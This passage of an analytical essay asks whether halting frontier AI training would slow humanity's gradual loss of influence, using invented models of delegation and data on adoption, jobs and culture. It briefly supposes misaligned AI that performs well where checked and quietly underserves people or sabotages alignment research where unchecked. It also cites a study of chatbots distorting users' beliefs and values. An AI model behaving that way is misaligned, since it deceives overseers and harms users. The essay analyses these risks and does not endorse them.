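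These numbers are invented, and they assume that alignment delays B only once. If each new generation of AI needs another month of checking, B falls behind every time. I think the two sides mainly disagree about whether the delay recurs. Defenders expect it to, partly because a company can't tell whether an AI is aligned without testing it, and a rival that skips the tests gets to market first. The sceptics expect aligned AI to take over the work of aligning its successors, which would remove most of the delay.

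Leaders could also agree to compete less. There are few leading AI companies and fewer leading countries, and AI might help them bargain. But each country would want its own AI to inspect the other's before trusting it, and neither may want to let a foreign AI inspect its systems. A leader might also knowingly accept the race, expecting to be rich and powerful for the rest of a very long life and willing to leave whatever remains to AI.

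### Would people put up with it?

*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that the main fault of gradual scenarios is that they give the public almost no role. It says they leave out collective agency, the way people decide what a technology means for them, organise and fight over it. Kulveit and colleagues, among others, describe a process in which each change feeds the next, whereas this paper argues that some changes would provoke a reaction that slows them down.

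Its examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The critique suggests that today's threatened workers may be better at organising because many are highly skilled, and that politics could split between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who have lost theirs to it. It also predicts that the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy will each lead to different results from those in the United States.

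This argument is a good objection to the idea that people would lose influence smoothly and worldwide. It would be very strange if hundreds of millions of people lost their jobs and nobody did anything. Forecasts of disempowerment could also help prevent it by alarming people early enough, and no extrapolation of current trends accounts for that.

However, people who resist may still lose. The critique concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Screenwriters had some power over the studios because the studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when people's work is no longer needed. They briefly consider revolt and expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to contain it. The critique gives good reasons to expect people to fight while they still have leverage, but much weaker reasons to think they would win a fight later.

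### Would losing control be so bad?

All of this assumes that people ought to keep their influence. Someone who judges outcomes without giving special weight to humans might disagree. Groups have often declined relative to others, and a peaceful decline need not be a tragedy if whoever comes next lives well. A milder objection is that people are selfish and often incompetent, so if a properly aligned AI governed better than they do, refusing to let it govern might be a serious mistake.

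The milder argument at least requires the AI to be good. The impartial argument depends on what AI systems would do with the future, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe gives little reassurance about that, because competition would favour whatever gained resources fastest. This might produce beings with rich and happy lives, or an enormous amount of industry that benefits nobody, and an impartial observer should care a great deal about which.

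In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) found the milder view alarmingly common among people working on AI in San Francisco. Teslo's examples include the essayist Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish full alignment, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

Alexander's condition that people check the AI before handing over control also matters for gradual disempowerment, because a ministry that automates one office after another never reaches a point at which anybody checks. Someone who favours a deliberate handover could still be horrified by an accidental one.

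People were already arguing publicly about what critics call "handoverism" when a news report drew Anthropic into the dispute in late November 2026. Citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also collected public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

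Amodei answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political reasons while building much the same products.

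Amodei's denial did not satisfy his critics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so the estimate is best treated as an impression. But Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, called the Axios framing uncharitable at best and found the denial consistent with everything he knew Amodei to have said in public.

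The gradual disempowerment thesis hardly depends on what Anthropic's leaders privately hope for, which outsiders cannot determine. It concerns the activity that Amodei defends, in which AI completes tasks from beginning to end. An autonomous weapon, for example, replaces a soldier who might have refused an order, even though it does not govern anyone. A country could vote unanimously against AI government and still automate its army, its tax office and most of its jobs. Amodei seems to see some of this, because he listed severe job disruption among the reasons deployment might have to slow or stop.

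Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with replacing people with machines. That is too strong, because voters could choose to be replaced at work and well paid for it. But Lovely points out that nobody has asked them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, their votes would also have less influence once machines had replaced them.

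### Losing influence to other people

The sceptics' dilemma seriously weakens the claim that everyone would lose influence, including the people who own AI companies and run governments. That could still happen if competition were fierce enough or leaders deluded enough. One sceptic tried to build the best case for it, assuming that alignment had been solved, and guessed that it was about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Defenders of the thesis have not described in much detail how a well-advised president or chief executive would end up powerless.

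Gradual disempowerment is easier to believe if AI systems are somewhat misaligned. They might do well at work that people can check and quietly serve people badly where they can't, without ever trying to seize power. This may not last, because people would use these systems for alignment research. If the systems helped, the problem would shrink, and if they sabotaged the research, the concern would again be takeover. They might also be bad at that kind of research. A halt could be justified in this case, but mostly for the reason people who fear takeover already give, that nobody knows how to align AI well enough.

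The dilemma fails for people who don't own or run much. Suppose the insurance company's AI refuses exactly the claims the company wants refused. The claims staff still lose their wages and their power to strike. An honest AI adviser can accurately explain what has happened to them, but it can't make the company need them again. The same goes for citizens whose government has replaced its police and tax base with AI. Better alignment might even make their position worse, because weapons that always obey are more useful to an autocrat.

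Most people could gradually lose their influence to a small number of other people even if AI systems always did as they were told, and nobody would have to stage a coup. Most of the sceptics' arguments support this possibility. Sceptics expect human owners to keep their wealth and officials to keep their powers, and they generally agree that everyone else could fare badly. This version of the threat could support a halt even if there were no risk of takeover.

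Losing influence to the people who control obedient AI is also a less extreme threat than the one in the paper. Those people could keep everyone else alive and comfortable at little expense to themselves if they wanted to, so extinction would be much less likely. How many people lose influence would depend on who owns the AI and whether voters can still remove the owners' political allies from office, and governments can change both without stopping anyone from training a model. A supporter of a halt who relies on this version has to argue that protecting most people's say in how they are governed is enough to justify one, without appealing to the risk of extinction.

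## Would a pause on training slow the loss of influence?

A halt can protect most people's influence only by changing what people hand over to AI, regardless of who gains the influence they lose. Existing models would stay in use, so the second premise, that a halt would slow the loss of influence, needs its own argument. Simple arithmetic shows what that argument depends on.

### The ceiling and the rate of adoption

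Let C be the capability ceiling, the share of human tasks and decisions that available AI could take over if everybody adopted it fully. Let D be the share that people have already handed over, and let a be the fraction of the gap between the two that they close each year. Then:

next year's D = D + a(C − D)

If a is 0.2, people close a fifth of the remaining gap to the ceiling C each year, and about half of the original gap in three years if C stays fixed. A halt on training stops C from rising, and a limit on delegation lowers a.

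The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose D starts at 10% and C at 40%, and without any policy C rises by 8 points a year until it reaches 100%. With a at 0.2, D rises in the first year by a fifth of the 30-point gap, to 16%. C rises to 48%, so the gap grows to 32 points even though people have delegated more. The delegation limit cuts a from 0.2 to 0.1.

| Policy | D after 3 years | D after 5 years | D after 10 years |
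|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 43% | 78% |
| Three-year pause, then the old growth | 25% | 32% | 61% |
| Delegation limit | 20% | 30% | 56% |
| Halt | 25% | 30% | 37% |
| Halt and delegation limit | 18% | 22% | 30% |

The halt has little effect at first, because most of what people delegate in the first three years is work that existing models could already do. The delegation limit has more effect for about five years. After that the halt has more effect, and the difference keeps growing, because D can never pass 40% under a halt. Under the delegation limit, D keeps following a rising ceiling and would eventually get close to 100%.

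The three-year pause mostly delays the loss of influence. After ten years D is 61%, a level it would have reached after about 7.4 years with no policy. The delay is a bit over two and a half years, slightly less than the length of the pause, because people keep adopting existing models while training is paused. The delay would be shorter if better chips and ideas accumulated during the pause and made progress faster afterwards.

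Supporters of a halt have to say how long it would last. A temporary pause of the kind Anthropic has discussed could give institutions time to prepare, but it would not by itself change the eventual outcome.

This arithmetic counts every task equally, although approving an air strike matters more than sorting the post. A country could hand over 40% of its tasks and lose much more or much less than 40% of its people's influence. The arithmetic also treats a delegation limit as only slowing the handover, but a law that permanently reserved certain decisions for people would, if people obeyed it, also cap the share of tasks handed over, whatever AI could do. Finally, D never falls in any of these cases, so a halt might stop people from losing more influence but would not restore what they had already lost.

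### What would keep improving during a halt?

The example assumes that a halt freezes C completely, which is unlikely. Developers can improve a finished model without repeating its main training run, for instance by tuning it on examples of good work or giving it a web browser. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed such techniques and measured each gain by the extra computing power in training that would have brought the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to increasing training computing power more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. Tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

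Those figures are three years old and come from a review of other people's results, but they still suggest a problem with enforcement. Inspectors might notice a training run that fills a data centre, but they would find it much harder to spot one that costs a hundredth as much, and far more people could afford one.

Much of the recent work concerns the harness, the program around a model that controls what it reads, which tools it can use and what it does next. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, collects results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 34% and 54% of the problems on a coding test, depending on the harness. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73% to 78%. Newer models may therefore gain less from a better harness, although scores that high also leave less room for a difference to appear.

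In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether a better harness lets a model do new things or only makes it more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. They had an AI coding agent repeatedly rewrite the harness around a small model, then compared the result with a model about six times the size in the original harness. On a test of predicting legal charges, the small model was right 16 percentage points more often with one attempt each. With 64 attempts each, the larger model got 60% of the cases right at least once, and the small model got 56%.

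A better harness sometimes did let a model do something new. In another test, a model had to name the producer of the film *Blow Out* by searching through documents. The original harness repeated the question as its second search, and the model never found the page it needed in 128 attempts. The improved harness searched for a name found in the first search, and the model answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts. But on the hard questions in that test, none of the chosen harnesses made the small model outperform a larger one.

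An insurer mostly needs reliability, because it can't process a claim 64 times and keep the right answer if it doesn't know which answer is right. A harness that turns occasional success into regular success therefore lets existing models do more ordinary work, but the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that many of the hardest jobs would stay with people until somebody trained a better model.

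*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a larger gain. On 30 made-up machine-learning research tasks, after a few rounds of revising the harness, agents on a low-effort setting beat those on the maximum-effort setting, with running costs up to 60% lower. But AI models judged these contests, so the result is weaker evidence about what an employer would notice.

Running costs matter because a model that can do a job may still be too expensive to use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of five to ten each year. It estimated that better algorithms accounted for about a factor of three, and that cheaper hardware and competition also contributed. If prices keep falling even fivefold a year, a task that costs $100 to do with AI today will cost $4 in two years. Some of the savings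 may come from training smaller models to match older ones, which a halt as defined here would allow because the new models would be no more capable than existing ones.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running the most advanced models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were getting bigger and reasoning for longer. A halt would remove much of the reason for that rise. Developers who could no longer compete on capability would probably compete on price and convenience instead, and adoption might speed up. If a rose from 0.2 to 0.3 as a result, D would be 30% after three years, slightly higher than with no policy. It would still be only 39% after ten years, so the halt would be worth having in the long run, but its supporters would find it hard to defend in the early years.

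A halt would also not cover models that developers have already trained but not released. Outsiders seldom know how capable these are, but tests by Britain's AI Security Institute give a hint. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version, which did better at hacking tests and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. A halt would need a rule on whether such a version counts as an existing model or a new one. In the invented example, if developers had a year of unreleased progress when the halt began, C would rise to 48% and stop there, and D would be 44% after ten years instead of 37%.

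Developers who were behind could also catch up. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was about as good at a set of hacking tasks as the best models released four months earlier. Catching up would give many more people access to AI nearly as capable as the best models, even though the best models would not improve.

A badly designed halt would allow much more progress than this. Governments might find it easiest to cap the computing power used in training and leave algorithms unregulated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relies on an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the recent growth in the length of task that AI can complete, and additional computing power for the rest. If a cap let C keep rising at 46% of its old speed, D would reach 57% after ten years, almost the same as under the delegation limit without any halt.

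Even 46% could be too low if AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. Tadepalli modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers, and found that it did in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability, and the model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would slow progress. Still, the result is a good reason to define a halt by what models can do as well as by how much computing power went into them. A capability limit is hard to apply in advance because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it exists, whereas inspectors can count chips before a training run starts.

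### What if the ceiling is already too high?

A lasting halt looks useful in the example because people keep 60% of tasks and decisions. It would be much less useful if something irreversible happened before D reached the ceiling.

Suppose people lose their ability to recover once D passes 30%. That happens shortly after year three with no policy and just before the end of year five with a halt, so the halt delays it by less than two years. If the tipping point is 45%, the halt prevents the loss, because D never reaches that level. The value of a halt therefore depends heavily on where the tipping point is, which nobody knows. Kulveit and colleagues list the search for such thresholds among their research questions.

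Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, have tried to calculate a threshold of this sort for human skill. In their model people learn by practising and forget when AI does the work for them. If H is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that they delegate, then skill changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting and ε is a small allowance for relearning from scratch. A second equation makes people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating. Losing skill therefore gives people a reason to delegate more, which costs them more skill. Recovery from near zero is extremely slow, because people with almost no skill have little to build on.

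The researchers then simulated people who had access to AI of varying ability, on a scale where 1 is expert level. When the AI was below 0.80, people kept more than 80% of full skill. At 0.90 they kept 16%. The steepest drop came at about 0.85, and the researchers estimate that GPT-4 was already at 0.86 in March 2023. If they are right, a halt now would freeze AI well above the level at which people can keep their skills.

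There are good reasons to doubt that the threshold exists. The 0.86 is an average of results on a general knowledge test, short programming problems, and medical and legal exams, and passing the bar exam doesn't show that an AI can run a law practice. Park and colleagues set the speed of forgetting separately for each of four fields, using a single measurement in each, and they acknowledge that the model therefore could not fail the test. The model also fitted school mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 well, but they measured delegation by internet access, and nearly all of that period came before capable chatbots.

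In simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved far more skill. Such a limit on delegation doesn't require anyone to stop training models.

Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, discusses another possible tipping point, from a model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. When people solve a problem themselves, they also add a little to what everybody knows, perhaps by posting the answer on a forum. If an AI agent solves it for them, they may not post anything. In the model, this can deplete shared knowledge until it settles at a low level, and beyond some point more accurate AI can leave people worse off. A halt would help if it came before that point. Kallel stresses that such a collapse is not inevitable, since it depends on how readily people stop making an effort, and would prefer to improve how people collect and check human knowledge.

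These models make a tipping point plausible, but neither gives a reliable estimate of where it is. That uncertainty favours acting early and combining a halt with limits on delegation. In the invented example, only the combination keeps D below 30% for ten years.

### How much progress would a halt prevent?

Over ten years, the benefit of a halt depends mainly on how far C would otherwise have risen, and forecasters disagree widely about that. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the latest forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's forecasters all expect that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers in the world. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody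 deliberately slows down.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He told Patel there was perhaps a 10–20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively within three years, because he did not think there was strong enough evidence that it could keep getting so much more out of a fixed pool of chips and data.

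These forecasts can replace the 8 points a year in the example. In the fast case below, C rises from 40% to 100% in two years. In the slow case, it rises by a little over 4 points a year and reaches 100% in 2040. All the other invented numbers stay the same.

| Progress without a halt | D after 10 years, no policy | With a delegation limit | With a halt | When the halt overtakes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
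| Fast | 88% | 65% | 37% | Year 3 |
| As in the first example | 78% | 56% | 37% | Year 6 |
| Slow | 61% | 44% | 37% | Year 8 |

The halt saves 51 points in the fast case and 24 in the slow one. In the slow case, a delegation limit does better than a halt for seven years and is only 7 points behind after ten. Someone who agrees with Erdil could reasonably limit delegation first and decide about a halt later.

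The fast case probably understates the difference. It keeps a at 0.2, which assumes that companies would adopt AI that outperforms every expert no faster than they adopt today's AI. Such AI could do much of the work of installing itself, so adoption could be faster. But physical work might take longer to automate than office work, so C might reach 100% later than this case assumes. A short pause would also help much less than a halt in this case. A three-year pause followed by the same two-year leap would leave D at 79% after ten years.

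The fast forecast rests mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI causing most of the acceleration. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. Lifland and colleagues had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive of those gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November. They were right to change their minds, but after such a large surprise they could be surprised again. Several of their simpler extrapolations agree on late 2027 or 2028, though these mostly draw on related evidence about how much AI is helping researchers now.

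Acceleration becomes self-sustaining in about half of Tadepalli's simulations, which puts the results between the two camps. The biggest uncertainty in the simulations is how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run for the same work, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

The fast forecast makes a halt look most valuable, but it also complicates the case for halting because of gradual disempowerment. In that forecast, AI might surpass people within about a year, and what follows may not be very gradual. Lifland and colleagues want a pause, or at least much slower development, chiefly because companies are not on track to align such AI. If progress is slow, gradual disempowerment has time to matter in its own right, but limits on delegation also have time to work.

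### Does it matter which part of society is at risk?

A halt would protect people's influence much better in some areas than in others. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people could lose their influence through many smaller shifts, without any single great advance in AI. Some of those shifts require better models than today's, but others need only wider use of existing models.

A halt has the strongest case in the economy. People who can still do something essential have bargaining power, even if AI does everything else. Tadepalli's model of AI research shows how strong this effect might be. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and computing power is unlimited, research output can be at most

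(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers would produce alone. Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. With 40% of tasks automated, the limit is about 3.7 times. With 90% automated, it is more than 360 times. Until AI can do nearly everything, the tasks left to people hold everything else back.

If the wider economy works in a similar way, a halt at 40% would keep employers dependent on human workers for as long as it lasted. It might also come while wages are high, since in the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse later. But it would not help everyone. A claims handler whose job is among the 40% would gain little from a shortage of electricians unless she retrained as one.

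Other economic changes can happen without better models. AISI reports that people increasingly trust AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. A halt could, however, ease the fear of future automation that discourages people from learning a skill. If students believed that AI would not improve for decades, they would have more reason to spend seven years learning a profession. A three-year pause would be unlikely to persuade them to do so, because they would still be students when it ended.

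A halt would do least to slow the loss of influence over culture. According to AISI, over a third of people in the UK have already used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The pressure on others to do the same depends far more on how many people use AI than on how capable it is. Companies can also keep using their existing models to test which messages hold people's attention. Better models might well be more persuasive, so a halt would prevent some harm. It would also slow the feedback loop in which AI-written text shapes later models, as with Microsoft's "Sydney", but the text would still reach people and any new models that the halt allowed.

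A pause would affect a state's reliance on officials differently from its reliance on taxpayers. Governments could use present models to draft legislation, process benefit claims and read enormous numbers of intercepted messages, and a halt would not restore any discretion officials lost as a result. Tax revenue would follow the economy, so a government would still need taxpayers for as long as employers needed workers.

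Replacing soldiers and police is harder because it takes machines that can act reliably in the physical world while people try to stop them. A halt might protect people most here, because rulers would depend on human soldiers for longer. But an army could do some of this work with cameras, drones and specialised software, which a halt on frontier training wouldn't restrict because they don't require the most capable general-purpose models.

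## How much influence could people lose to models that already exist?

Nobody has directly measured how much influence people have lost to existing models. Researchers count the firms that use AI, the tasks people give it and the young workers whom employers don't hire, but none of these counts measures influence. For example, an insurer that uses AI to tidy up its letters counts as an adopter just as much as one that lets AI refuse claims.

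### How many firms use AI?

The main official figures on AI use come from the US Census Bureau, which asks hundreds of thousands of businesses whether they have used it in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question from producing goods and services to any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of a special supplement to the same survey, also weights firms by number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the bureau's figures with a survey of individuals.

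| What the survey counts | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals who say they use generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |

These figures differ by a factor of four, although they describe the same country at nearly the same time. The last figure is higher than the one before it, perhaps because some staff use chatbots that their managers don't know about.

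Most of this use is light. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American executives, called adoption widespread but shallow. But 50–60% of very large firms in finance, information and professional services use AI, and those firms have far more influence over how an economy runs than the average restaurant does.

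AI adoption is growing steadily but not explosively. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 17% to 20% between December and early May, and TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter. If the share rose from 18% to 21% in about half a year, firms were closing the gap to universal use at roughly 7% a year. The earlier invented example assumed that people close 20% of their gap each year. At 7%, they would have handed over about 45% of tasks after ten years with no policy and about 25% under a halt.

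This loss is slower than in the original example, but the survey measures only whether a firm uses AI at all. If a bank adopted a chatbot in 2024 and automated half its lending decisions in 2027, the second step would not change the figure.

### Do people hand over whole tasks?

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed data on how people use Claude. The company uses AI to sort conversations into automated ones, where the user asks for a finished result and contributes little else, and assisted ones, where the user works with Claude or learns from it.

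Better models do not always make people delegate more, at least in a chat window. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. The trend had reversed by November, when 52% of conversations on its chat site were assisted and 45% were automated, according to Anthropic. PPC Land reported that the assisted share was 53% in February 2026, even though models had improved throughout this period.

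Much of the delegation happens where businesses connect Claude directly to their own software, and most of that use is automated. Anthropic (2026) found that two kinds of automated work had at least doubled their share of this traffic in the three months to February. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was monitoring financial markets and proposing investments.

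In June, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model carry out long tasks on a user's computer. An AI classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of work. For example, someone writing a blog post typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in the chat products but wrote a single prompt in Claude Code.

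Claude Code users more often had the most capable models, but the difference in delegation persisted when both groups used the same model. This suggests that delegation could keep growing even if training halted, since a company might well put an existing model into a product that encourages people to let it work unsupervised. However, people who like delegating presumably choose Claude Code, so the comparison probably exaggerates the product's effect.

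However, people may delegate less as they gain experience with AI. Anthropic's February data show that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks to Claude, and more likely to revise work with it. They also got successful results more often. The difference would be reassuring if it came from people learning to stay involved, but early users may simply differ from later ones, and the data leave out anyone who gave up on Claude.

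Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to how they used Claude. Those who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and they reported learning as much as everybody else. But people can be satisfied with a situation that later harms them, as in Duvenaud's turkey analogy, and Anthropic points out that they can lose skills while believing they are learning. The sample was also unrepresentative of the general public, since 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, against 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

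### Are young workers losing out?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, updated in August) is the best-known evidence that AI has begun to reduce employers' need for people. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up.

From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Older workers in the exposed occupations showed no comparable gap.

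Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it for help. One would expect this pattern if AI were doing work that firms used to give to beginners.

There are good reasons for caution. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, and the gap between more and less exposed occupations is smaller in national surveys. Exposed occupations were already following a different trend around the pandemic. Most importantly, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations halves, from about 18 percentage points to 9, once the researchers adjust for how many workers in each occupation went to college. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work,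 it falls to 8 points and is no longer statistically significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be how AI has its effect, since a graduate's main advantage is the kind of written knowledge that AI also has. They also argue that the later fall was not just a correction, because exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they argue that higher interest rates do not explain why beginners suffered more than others. These replies are reasonable, but the researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

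In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people who had not been to college. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change this conclusion.

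Both studies could be right. A graduate who wanted to write software and now manages a café is employed, so the change doesn't show up in the unemployment rate. Anthropic found a similar pattern in the same household survey. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat, but the rate at which young people started jobs in those occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. That fall was only just statistically significant.

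Other economists are less persuaded. A review from Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October. In the Census supplement that Tabarrok describes, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. However, a firm that hires slightly fewer beginners each year could honestly report no change every time.

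AI has probably made it harder for some young people to enter some occupations, but there is no sign yet that it has reduced employment overall. In the ADP sample, total employment grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Workers as a group have not lost their bargaining power to AI, but the people who have lost most so far were never hired, so they can't strike.

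### Has AI done enough work to show up in productivity?

If AI were doing a large share of the economy's work, each hour of human work should produce noticeably more. The economist Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, sees some signs of this but calls them "debatable and not large". In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom.

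Those gains came from spending on AI and from people spending more because their AI shares had risen. They don't measure how much work AI has taken over, and Furman deliberately left productivity out of the calculation. He also warns that he used only one model of the economy.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues take much the same view of productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They think AI has had a small effect so far and that the recent improvement in American productivity probably has older causes, and they expect most of the transition to come later. Low productivity gains are decent evidence that people have not yet handed over a large share of economic work to AI, but they would not reveal a loss of influence that saved nobody any time. GDP would also not show, for example, that a minister had stopped thinking about a decision because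 an AI system had recommended what to do.

### Who is shaping culture?

AI already produces a large share of some kinds of new material. Graphite, a search marketing firm, ran 65,000 English-language web articles through an AI detector in 2025 and estimated that AI was writing about half of new articles. Deezer, a music streaming service, said in November 2025 that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated.

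People may not have been reading or listening to much of this AI-generated content. Deezer estimated that AI music made up only about 0.5% of streams, and believed that much of that was fraud by uploaders trying to collect royalties. Graphite found that the AI share of articles had stopped growing in 2024 and that these articles rarely appeared in search results. Both estimates come from companies with something to sell and rely on AI detectors, which make mistakes. Even so, the gap between how much content AI produces and how much of it people pay attention to is large enough that AI's share of content is a poor measure of its cultural influence.

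Experiments on persuasion give more direct evidence, because they measure whether people change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Tuning a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Both mattered more than using a larger model. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

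A political party could therefore get much better propaganda out of an existing model during a halt, but it would still need people to listen. The participants had agreed to a conversation about politics, which most voters try to avoid, so the experiment shows what AI can do to a willing audience but is little guide to how a whole electorate would respond.

For *Who's in Charge?*, the analysis of chatbot use, four researchers worked with Anthropic and used AI to examine 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude for signs that users might come to believe false things, adopt values that were not their own, or act against their values. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of distorted values in about 1 in 2,100, and of distorted actions in about 1 in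 6,000. Milder versions were much more common, at roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner and apparently sent its words unchanged. Users rated worrying conversations like these more highly than others, so training models to please people could make the problem worse. Such conversations seemed to become more common over time, although the researchers could not tell whether the models or the users had changed.

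These rates are low, but so many people use chatbots that they can still mean many conversations. The study used an AI to judge the potential for harm from transcripts, and did not follow anybody afterwards. The rates also don't measure society's loss. A million people could each take bad relationship advice from Claude and still vote, work and argue much as before, whereas a newspaper could change a country's politics by letting AI choose its front page.

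### What have governments handed over?

Evidence about states consists mainly of cases, and several of the clearest involve systems far less capable than today's models.

In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft a law to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. His colleagues passed it unanimously, not knowing that ChatGPT had written it until he told them afterwards. The law was harmless, and the councillors kept their formal power because they could have voted it down. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a more ambitious plan to use AI to write new laws and review existing ones.

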